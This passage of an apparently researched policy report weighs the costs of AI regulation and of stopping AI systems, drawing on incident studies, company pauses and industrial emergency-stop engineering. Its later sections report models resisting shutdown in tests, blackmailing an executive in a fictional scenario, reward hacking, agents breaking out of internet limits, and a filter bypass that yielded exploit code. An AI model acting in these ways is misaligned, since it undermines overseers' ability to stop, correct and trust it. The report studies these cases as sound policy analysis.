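|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | $56.40 | 13,082 | $89 million |
| 120 | $56.40 | 52,326 | $354 million |
| 120 | $148 | 52,326 | $929 million |
| 400 | $56.40 | 52,326 | $1.18 billion |
| 580 | $56.40 | 52,326 | $1.71 billion |

The state did not know how many of the 52,326 firms under its privacy law would have to do an assessment, so it averaged three scenarios to estimate the cost at $207 million.

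Rinehart concludes that official estimates are systematically too low, but his first-year results are mixed. ChatGPT's estimate was 90 to 250 hours, a range that includes the official 120. For a proposed federal reporting rule, the official estimate was 333 hours per company, and the three models' estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140. The results for later years support his conclusion more consistently. California expected the risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours annually after the first year, and all three models' estimates were at least 40.

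That agreement is weak evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same text and their estimates weren't based on timesheets. It would be useful to test them on an old rule for which firms recorded their hours. Rinehart himself calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a "gut check". His ten-year totals call for even more caution. The official costs he quotes for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or at most $765 million over ten years. He puts the official ten-year cost at $4.4 billion to $7 billion. Discounting future costs should make the total smaller, so his figure looks about nine times too high.

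Official estimates can also be unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 US Government Accountability Office review, which found that one agency had underestimated the burden of its paperwork by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated its own by more than 12 million hours.

### State laws on frontier developers

Several states have written rules for the few companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

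Rinehart also used language models to estimate the hours needed to comply with an earlier version of the New York law. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $150 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $421,500, or 0.08 per cent of $500 million in revenue. A developer of that size could afford to comply even if the work took ten times as many hours.

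Audits would add to the cost of compliance. The Future Society allows about €410,000 for outside evaluation of the largest models, which gives a rough idea of what an audit might cost, though one that only checks documents would cost less than one that repeats the tests. These estimates exclude the cost of delay, but a requirement to publish a plan or report an incident need not delay a release.

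### Overhead inside ordinary companies

Most companies that use AI will never train a large model, and their costs depend more on timing and staff. In ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (October 2026), David Menninger of the research firm ISG said the biggest governance cost in many companies came from adding controls to projects that had started without them, which can delay a launch by months. If an AI tool would save a company $100,000 a month, a three-month delay costs $300,000, roughly ten times the EU study's estimate for a year of compliance. Enza Iannopollo of Forrester, another research firm, said in the same article that manual checks become a bottleneck as the number of projects grows. Both firms sell advice to companies with these problems, and neither analyst gave a figure for governance alone.

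Human review is expensive because the work grows with the number of decisions. ISG's research indicates that people still assist with or check 90 per cent of AI-enabled work. The EU study allows 27 hours and a tenth of a full-time post for human oversight of each system. A tenth of a post is about 182 hours a year, which is enough for someone to watch for faults and stop the system, but not to review every decision. A lender that spent ten minutes reviewing each of 1,000 applications a month would need 2,000 hours a year. At €32 an hour, that would cost €64,000, about ten times what the study allows for the post.

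A California bill, AB 1018, as drafted in July 2025, would have let people ask for a human decision in many cases and appeal against an automated one. AEI reports that the University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year afterwards to comply. Those figures cover all the bill's duties, so the share for human review is unclear. For private firms, Rinehart again used language models, whose estimates ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million per firm over ten years.

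Menninger recommends thresholds so that people review only the highest-stakes cases. If the lender's staff checked one application in ten, the cost would fall to €6,400 a year. The saving is real only if the system identifies risky applications accurately, because nobody reviews a wrong decision that it scores as safe.

### What benefit do the estimates count?

Most of these estimates do not quantify any benefits. Mueller, The Future Society and Rinehart compare costs with profits, investment or other costs. The European Commission lists benefits, such as safety, legal certainty and trust, but does not estimate their monetary value.

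For a system that could cause a €1 million failure, rules costing €29,277 a year pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of that failure by about three percentage points. For a system that could do €100 million of damage, a reduction of 0.03 percentage points is enough. This supports strict rules for a few dangerous systems and light ones for the rest.

Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), commissioned by the UK government, modelled a central AI regulator and, alternatively, changes to existing regulators' rules. The consultancy estimated how each would affect AI companies' revenue through bans, compliance costs, customers' trust and investors' uncertainty. It found that greater trust could offset a significant part of the cost, but warned that the evidence on trust was thin. It could not put a value on the harm that regulation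 would prevent.

In Frontier Economics' model, trust counts as a benefit because people buy more AI products, whether or not those products have become safer, and a ban counts only as lost revenue. Frontier Economics assumed that, under a central regulator, 3.25 per cent of AI firms would be banned from selling and about 8 per cent would have high-risk duties. In the 2020 UK market, that would mean about £254 million a year in lost sales from bans, but only about £11 million in compliance costs for high-risk products. Customers would spend some of the £254 million on other things. The banned products are also presumably the most harmful ones, so leaving out that harm makes bans look like the most wasteful part of a law when they are probably the most protective.

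### When a US agency cannot price the benefit

In the United States, a rule can be at risk if the agency's analysis leaves out a benefit. Since 1993, a presidential order has required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules and to adopt a rule only if the benefits justify the costs. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews the analysis and can send a rule back. Companies can then challenge the final rule in court. In 2011, a federal appeals court threw out a rule on the election of company directors because the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly assessed its economic effects.

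Suppose an agency wants AI developers to run safety tests that cost $300 million a year, to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened. The agency can estimate the cost from hours and wages, but it has no failure rate from which to calculate the benefit. If it leaves the benefit blank, its analysis shows a loss of $300 million a year. It could instead report how many expected deaths the rule would have to prevent to break even, which is about 21 a year at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million each. Opponents could still say that nobody has shown the rule would prevent any deaths.

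In practice, the duty blocks fewer rules than this suggests. The 1993 order allows for benefits that agencies cannot quantify. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 per cent of rules during the office's review and that the office sent back less than 1 per cent. Courts have usually accepted an agency's choices if it gave reasons for them. Cass Sunstein, a law professor and another former head of the office, has suggested that even a $600 million rule against financial crises could survive in court without the agency putting a figure on its benefits.

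A president can make the test harder to pass. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's cost. The offset doesn't depend on a rule's benefits, so a rule that prevented a disaster would face the same obstacle as a useless one. These orders do not bind Congress or the states, so California, New York and Illinois could pass their laws without meeting the orders' requirements.

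### Do fixed costs favour large firms?

Many compliance costs are the same for a start-up as for a large firm. Critics conclude that regulation protects large firms from competition, and figures from Frontier Economics support them. Frontier estimates that compliance costs £33,906 per high-risk product for small and medium-sized firms and £28,252 for large ones, which it assumes are better prepared. In its data for 2020, the average small AI firm has two products and revenue of about £1.8 million. If both products are high-risk, compliance costs the firm 3.8 per cent of its revenue. A large firm with ten products, all high-risk, spends 0.4 per cent.

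*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, cites a working paper which found that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and cut the value users got from the market by about a third. Some of those apps may have handled personal data badly, and the estimate of lost value would not include that harm.

Lawmakers can exempt small firms. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so a company that crosses it can afford a few thousand hours of compliance work. As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms will eventually cross the threshold too. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have addressed this by also requiring that the training cost more than $100 million.

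Exempting small firms works less well for rules about how people use AI. The Commission refused to exempt them from the high-risk duties because a small company's software can affect millions of people. It instead offered practical help, including supervised settings for testing products. The argument about fixed costs is therefore weak against the state laws on frontier developers and much stronger against the EU's high-risk rules.

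### Will AI do the paperwork?

The LawAI paper argues that AI will make compliance cheaper. AI agents could test models for dangerous abilities, write the required reports, follow changes in the law and answer regulators' questions. Other duties would stay expensive, because AI agents cannot guard a data centre or shorten a six-month waiting period set by law.

By the EU study's figures, the savings depend heavily on which tasks AI takes over. If AI did 80 per cent of the 343 hours, the yearly cost per system would fall from €29,277 to about €20,500, a saving of 30 per cent. Most of the remaining cost is for extra staff and security testing. AI might take over some of that work too, but the staff include the people who are supposed to oversee the system.

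The paper proposes that some laws include an "automatability trigger", so that they take effect only once compliance is cheap. In its example, a law would control the export of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the government found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent.

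If dangerous models are rare, many of the tool's warnings would be false even at that error rate, and experts would have to examine each one. A developer might accept that for a $10 million model. The greater danger, which the paper acknowledges, is that AI may become able to help with pathogens before a tool can reliably detect that ability. The trigger would then keep compliance costs at zero when the law was most needed. A legislature could limit that risk by setting a date on which the law takes effect even if no such tool exists.

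## What does it cost to stop an AI system, and do the stops work?

A shutdown mechanism costs little until someone uses it, and then the cost depends on what is being stopped. Cutting off a running system may leave a payment half made or a file half written. Withdrawing a product takes it away from every customer, including those who used it safely. Pausing training doesn't affect current products, but it delays the next one and may leave expensive computers idle.

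The benefits differ too. A cut-off limits a growing loss, a withdrawal prevents further harm from a product already in use, and a pause gives the developer time to fix a problem before release.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which someone or something stopped the AI system. He developed his coding rules on 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the database in May 2026, then applied the finished rules to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he registered in advance, though he had already looked at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents.

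He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80 per cent). The other 241 break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency or official | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
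| A built-in technical cut-off | 32 | 13% |

In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was posting racist messages. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro.

Many of these systems had no shutdown mechanism, so the 80 per cent is not a failure rate for such mechanisms. Perez also does not count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. A Californian shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one running into a small child, but the incident is counted as one without a stop. This rule is hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests counts as a stop, although it came after one of the cars had killed a pedestrian. So does a court ruling against Robodebt, although the government had already stopped using the disputed method to raise debts.

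Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. He found none that was impossible to stop in principle. In 340 cases, someone had the means and the authority but did not use them. The other 632 could have been stopped if the technology had existed in 126 cases and the legal or institutional authority in 506. For example, American courts used the COMPAS software for years to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

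The pattern reverses for autonomous systems, where technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases in which a stop was possible but absent. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots. Technology was also the usual gap where the harm was physical. This affects the likely cost of a remedy, because a legislature can give an agency the power to suspend a scoring system without any new technology, whereas a car that fails to recognise a lorry needs better hazard detection. Autonomous systems were stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for the least autonomous ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because they are more dangerous or because people watch them more closely.

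The classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60 per cent. They would often have agreed by chance, because most incidents had no stop. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed the classifications of five.

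The finding about legal authority depends particularly on Perez's decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen such content before it appears. Reclassifying 190 of the 506 legal cases as technical would make the two categories equal.

The database also misses many successful stops. If built-in cut-offs ended 10,000 faulty runs a year before they did damage, few would make the news, and the 13 per cent in the table would hardly change. The study therefore cannot show that technical cut-offs work less well than courts or agencies. It doesn't record costs either, so it cannot show which of the 972 systems would have been worth stopping.

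### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Its older models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

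No total cost is known, but some losses are clear. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), paid plans were to include Fable 5 for 14 days, until 22 June. Subscribers therefore lost the last ten days. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June. After the model came back, plans briefly included it again, for up to half of the weekly usage limit. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software also lost access, and only some American ones regained it before July.

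The withdrawal's benefit depends on what attackers could have done with the models in those 18 days. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost no capability away from attackers.

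That is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. The episode led to a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but Anthropic could have added the filter without withdrawing the model.

If 10 million people each lost 50 cents a day by using the next best model, the 18-day withdrawal would have cost $90 million. It would break even if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by nine percentage points. A two-day suspension, long enough for government testers to try the technique on other models, would have cost $10 million and needed a reduction of only one point. A short stop can therefore be reasonable on weak evidence, but continuing it requires a stronger case as the costs mount.

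A more selective stop would also have cost less. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks would let a company cut off some users and keep serving the rest, but they would take staff time and reduce every user's privacy.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a legal process, provided that the process was transparent and based on technical facts. But it argued that requiring every company to withdraw a model over one narrow weakness would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

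### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI interrupted its work several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In early August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Under that framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt development at this level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. As Perez notes, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and development continued.

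On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had also paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September.

The August measures did not prevent another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

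Anthropic has also paused and reversed training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published in August, says that in February it undid part of the training of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after finding that the model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze some of its simulated training environments. It had announced neither step at the time. The company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests, according to the same disclosure.

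No cost is publicly known for any of these pauses. If a developer spends $200 million a month on computing for training, leaving the machines idle for half a month wastes $100 million. The loss is smaller if the developer can use them to serve customers or test safeguards in the meantime. Shelving a release costs the company the extra profit the new model would have earned over the one already on sale, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost less than withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would have.

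The benefits are just as hard to establish. Stopping the faulty run on 20 September ended a known problem but meant losing that run. The wider pause could prevent similar problems in other runs, but nobody can observe how many would have occurred without it.

### How rivals change the price of a pause

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in a new model. A one-month pause would cut the chance of a $10 billion failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which lowers the expected loss by $100 million. The delay costs $60 million in profit, so the developer gains $40 million by pausing if it has no close rivals and is liable for the whole loss.

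Now suppose a rival is about to launch a similar model. Some customers switch during the pause and never return, which costs the developer another $80 million, so the same pause now loses $40 million overall. For society, most of that $80 million is a transfer to the rival rather than a loss. But if the rival's model has the same flaw, the customers who switch are still exposed to it, and the pause prevents less harm.

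This problem was behind a policy change that Anthropic made in February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The July version of the policy describes three competitive situations and commits Anthropic to delay "as needed" in two of them.

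The new policy is weakest when developers are nearly level in the race, which is when they are all most tempted to cut testing short. A firm pledge also gives rivals some assurance that they can slow down without losing customers to the company that made it. Supporters of the change can argue, however, that a careful developer that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead.

If both developers in the example pause for the same month, neither takes the other's customers, and each gains $40 million again. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day.

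A joint pause works only if each company can verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic's two earlier interruptions stayed secret for months, so outsiders evidently cannot tell from a company's products whether it is training a model. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would help, but they would have access to commercial secrets.

### Who has the legal power to stop an AI system?

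Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those seven provide a way to stop a system in operation.

- The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. The organisation that uses the system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, but no public authority can press the button.
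- A South Korean law lets government agencies request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent danger to life. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
- Vietnam's AI law requires developers and providers to respond to serious incidents by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and lets the authorities order a suspension or recall.

The European requirement may miss many of the systems that are hardest to stop. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most AI agents fall under the Act, but not all count as high-risk. High-risk agents will not have to comply until the postponed high-risk duties take effect.

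The European Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, more than the profit from keeping most products on sale a little longer.

The United States has no AI law that lets an official halt a running system, which is why the government used export controls against Fable 5. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Large developers would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users, block a particular pattern of use or shut the system down. The cost of a stop depends on which of these is used. Blocking one pattern of use, which is close to what Anthropic eventually did with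 its new filter, would have left Fable 5 available for everything else.

Officials who can stop an AI system may stop it when they shouldn't. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that considers the cost of stopping a system.

We found no estimate of what these stop requirements cost, but staffing gives a rough idea. Keeping one person on duty around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours, or about €280,000 at the €32 an hour used in the EU's cost study. In that study, human oversight takes a tenth of a post per system, or about €5,800. A company with 50 systems could share one duty rota among them for a similar amount, about €5,600 each, but a start-up with one system would have to pay for the whole rota or rely on someone answering the phone at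 night.

One switch may not be enough to stop an AI agent. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene, from the model itself to the power supply, and different companies often control them. If the provider stops the model, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. No switch can recall a message or payment that has already gone out. Companies therefore need to agree beforehand on who stops what and in which order, but none of the laws Perez examined requires this.

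### Can an AI system resist being stopped?

An AI agent may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. For example, switching off an agent whose only goal is to complete deliveries works against that goal if the agent expects to complete more by staying on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the likely result of staying on will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the off button, while one that prefers the result of being off will try to get it pressed.

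Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes that this makes dangerous agents hard to stop. Thornley assumes that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that an urgent request to stop gives the agent evidence that carrying on could do great harm, so an agent that cares even moderately about people's wishes would have a reason to comply. This reply depends on developers being able to build such agents, and the philosopher Sven Neth has argued that even an agent designed to learn what people want might not always let them switch it off.

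The best-known shutdown tests come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

The models' resistance to shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when the researchers added that this instruction took priority over every other. Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance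 came from unclear instructions, and notes that the task involved no serious harm.

Perez draws a more worrying lesson from the same research, arguing that no one should rely on instructions alone. Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it came from the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user's message, which is the opposite of what a developer would expect. Even if systems resisted only 2 per cent of shutdown commands, 20,000 commands would fail in a year with a million of them.

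These laboratory rates are weak evidence of how often AI systems resist shutdown in real use. In an Anthropic experiment set at a fictional company, models facing replacement blackmailed an executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. In a separate test using realistic, harmless situations, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16 per cent, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour measured. Perez found only two cases of resistance among his 1,213 incidents, and neither clearly shows a system trying to keep itself running. In one, a robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in the other, xAI's Grok chatbot kept raising a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. But the database contains few autonomous systems, and the models in Schlatter's study date from 2025.

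Agents can also stop too easily. Perez describes one that shut itself down and deleted its files when a stranger it mistook for its owner told it to. An agent trained to obey every request to stop would be easier to sabotage, so a shutdown mechanism has to check who is giving the order.

### What would it cost to build agents that accept shutdown?

Thorstad argues that some proposed methods for keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown carry a high safety tax. His example is a training method that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues published in 2026. It is meant to produce agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Such an agent does its best while it runs but makes no effort to run longer, so it has no reason to resist a shutdown.

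The researchers tested the method in simple computer games in which an agent moves around a grid, collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. Suppose the short game has one coin and the long game has two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects two. An agent trained with the new method presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average, a loss of 25 per cent. If the long game had 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the other would average 50.5, a loss of almost half. If there were ten possible game lengths and nearly all the coins were in the longest game, the agent trained with the new method would lose about 90 per cent.

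Cullen and colleagues report near-perfect usefulness, but their measure compares each agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length, so it leaves out the coins the agent gave up by ending the game early. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness, and he reads their method as a deliberate compromise.

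In these games, an agent earns the extra coins by delaying its own shutdown, which the method is meant to discourage. Some of the lost coins are therefore an intended result of the safety feature rather than a side effect. The loss in performance would be small for an agent that books travel and rarely gains by running longer, but large for one that manages a project over several months. Results from simple games cannot show how large either loss would be.

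Whether the tax is worthwhile also depends on how well people can stop the agent from outside. Perez points out that a language model only produces text, and other software turns the text into actions. An operator can revoke that software's passwords or close its accounts without the model's cooperation. This is harder if the agent can interfere with those controls, so it must not have access to them.

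Suppose an agent earns $1 million a year, and training it to accept shutdown would cost 25 per cent of that, or $250,000. Without any means of stopping it, the agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. If the training halved that risk, it would save $500,000 and be worth the cost. But if outside controls already prevented 90 per cent of the loss, the training could save at most $100,000, less than half of what it costs.

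## How have other industries priced emergency stops?

The red button beside an escalator is one of the simplest shutdown mechanisms, since anyone can press it without training or permission. It can still fail if people don't press it in an emergency, or if they press it when nothing is wrong.

The first kind of failure killed a man at Davis station, near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, he fell at the bottom of an escalator, which caught his clothing and tightened it around his throat. He died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. According to Perez, the escalator kept running until a transit employee stopped it at 5:21.

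The second kind is routine in Mumbai. Mishra's *Mumbai* (2024) reports that Central Railway's roughly 150 escalators stopped about 21,000 times a month, and that people misusing the stop button caused about 18,000 of those stops. The railway assigned 100 employees a day to restart the escalators. Elevator World's *Escalator Stops Plague Western Railway Station in India* (2024) reports that 106 escalators on the city's Western Railway stopped more than 193,000 times in 2023, and that each restart took 30 to 45 minutes. Even at 30 minutes per restart, each escalator was stopped for an average of about two and a half hours a day. Some of the culprits were porters, who get more work when passengers have to carry luggage up the stairs.

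Hiding the button reduces false alarms but delays rescues. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. After the Davis death, Boston's authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. Axios (2026) reported that a bystander pressed the button when the same escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, and Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. One rescue can't prove that the campaign worked, but such advice costs very little. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), for example, tells riders to note where the buttons are as they approach.

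### How process plants design for both errors

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic shutdown systems. Sensors measure something such as pressure, and a controller closes valves if the reading exceeds a limit. Engineers call this shutdown a trip, and a spurious trip is one that happens when nothing is wrong. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system will not respond when it is needed.

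Industry standards cover both failures to act and unnecessary shutdowns, known as spurious trips. *TPK4120* (Vatn, 2022), a set of university lecture notes, describes four grades of reliability for systems that rarely have to act. The lowest grade allows a failure probability of up to one in ten, and the highest requires less than one in 10,000. A related standard requires designers to state the highest rate of spurious trips they will accept. But *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) notes that the standard gives no formula for calculating that rate and that safety engineers often ignore the requirement.

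Designers can trade missed emergencies against false alarms by installing several sensors and choosing how many must agree before the plant shuts down. Suppose each sensor misses a real emergency with probability p, gives a false signal in any year with probability s, and fails independently of the others.

In a plant with two independent shutdown channels, p is the probability that a channel misses an emergency and s is the probability that it gives a false signal. If either channel can trip the plant, the system misses an emergency only when both channels do, with probability p². One false signal is enough to cause a false trip, so the probability of a false trip is 1 − (1 − s)² = 2s − s², or about 2s when s is small. If both channels must agree, the probability of a missed emergency rises to about 2p when p is small, and the probability of a false trip falls to s².

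With three independent channels, any two of which can trip the plant, the system misses an emergency if at least two channels miss it. If each channel misses with probability p, the probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small. Likewise, if each channel signals falsely with probability s, the probability of a false trip is about 3s².

The table uses p = s = 0.01. It assumes one real emergency every ten years, a $50 million loss if the system misses it, and a cost of $500,000 per false trip. The false-trip figure fits *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018), in which the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell says an unnecessary shutdown can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

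| Channels needed to trip the plant | Missed trip | False trip | Missed trip at 0.01 | False trip at 0.01 | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | p | s | 0.01 | 0.01 | $55,000 |
| Either of two | p² | 2s | 0.0001 | 0.02 | $10,500 |
| Both of two | 2p | s² | 0.02 | 0.0001 | $100,050 |
| Two of three | 3p² | 3s² | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | $1,650 |

Adding a second channel that can trip the plant alone saves $44,500 a year. Adding a third, and requiring any two to agree before a trip, saves another $8,850, so the third channel is worth buying only if it costs less than that. If a false trip cost $5,000, the expected loss would be $600 when either of two channels can trip the plant and about $1,500 when two of three must agree, so the third channel would increase the loss even if it were free. The best arrangement therefore depends on the cost of a false trip as well as that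 of a disaster. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), from the safety consultancy Kenexis, recommends a single device wherever one can meet the targets for both safety and false trips, because it is the cheapest and easiest to maintain.

### Why real channels do worse

The simple formulas underestimate the probability of a missed trip when staff test channels on the same day. PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), from a refining trade journal, also starts from 0.01 but gives missed-trip probabilities of 0.00013 when either of two channels can trigger the stop and 0.0004 when two of three must agree, about a third higher than in the table. Vatn explains that the difference arises because a fault in a safety device can stay hidden until the next test. Each device is therefore least reliable just before its test, and two devices tested together are least reliable at the same time. Testing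 one of them halfway between the other's tests reduces the missed-trip probability by 38 per cent, at almost no extra cost.

A common-cause failure, in which one fault affects several channels at once, can make spurious trips much more frequent. Taken as hourly rates, Kenexis' example figures give one spurious trip every 25 years for a single channel and one every 13,000 years for two-of-three voting. Ye's formula includes a share of faults that affect all the channels together. If that share is 5 per cent, two-of-three voting produces a spurious trip about every 490 years. That is still 19 times longer than the interval for a single channel, but the shared faults now cause nearly all the trips. Three AI monitors voting on whether to stop an agent would have the same problem if they ran on similar models.

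A shutdown system also depends on people taking its signals seriously. Ye warns that operators may switch off a system if frequent false shutdowns make them lose trust in it. In 2014, alarms warned of high pressure at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, but the staff attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. Perez reports that the toxic gas released there killed four workers.

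Engineers call a fault that causes a false trip a "safe failure", but the plant then has to restart. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Safety Digest* reports, citing an industry safety body, that incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation. If that is a rate per hour, a 24-hour restart carries as much risk as five days of normal running. Counting only lost production therefore understates the cost of a false trip.

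A false trip is occasionally useful. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, they found it only because the software had accidentally shut the plant down.

### Nuclear reactor trips

When a nuclear reactor trips, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Many reactors trip only if at least two of three or two of four sensors detect a problem, so one faulty sensor cannot shut them down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output each day it is offline. At $40 per megawatt-hour, that output is worth $960,000, minus a small saving on fuel.

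According to industry figures, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic trips a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. If a reactor loses a day of output with each trip, six fewer trips save it almost $6 million a year. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that compared plants' records and spread good practice. Owners also improved the pumps and controls whose faults had caused trips.

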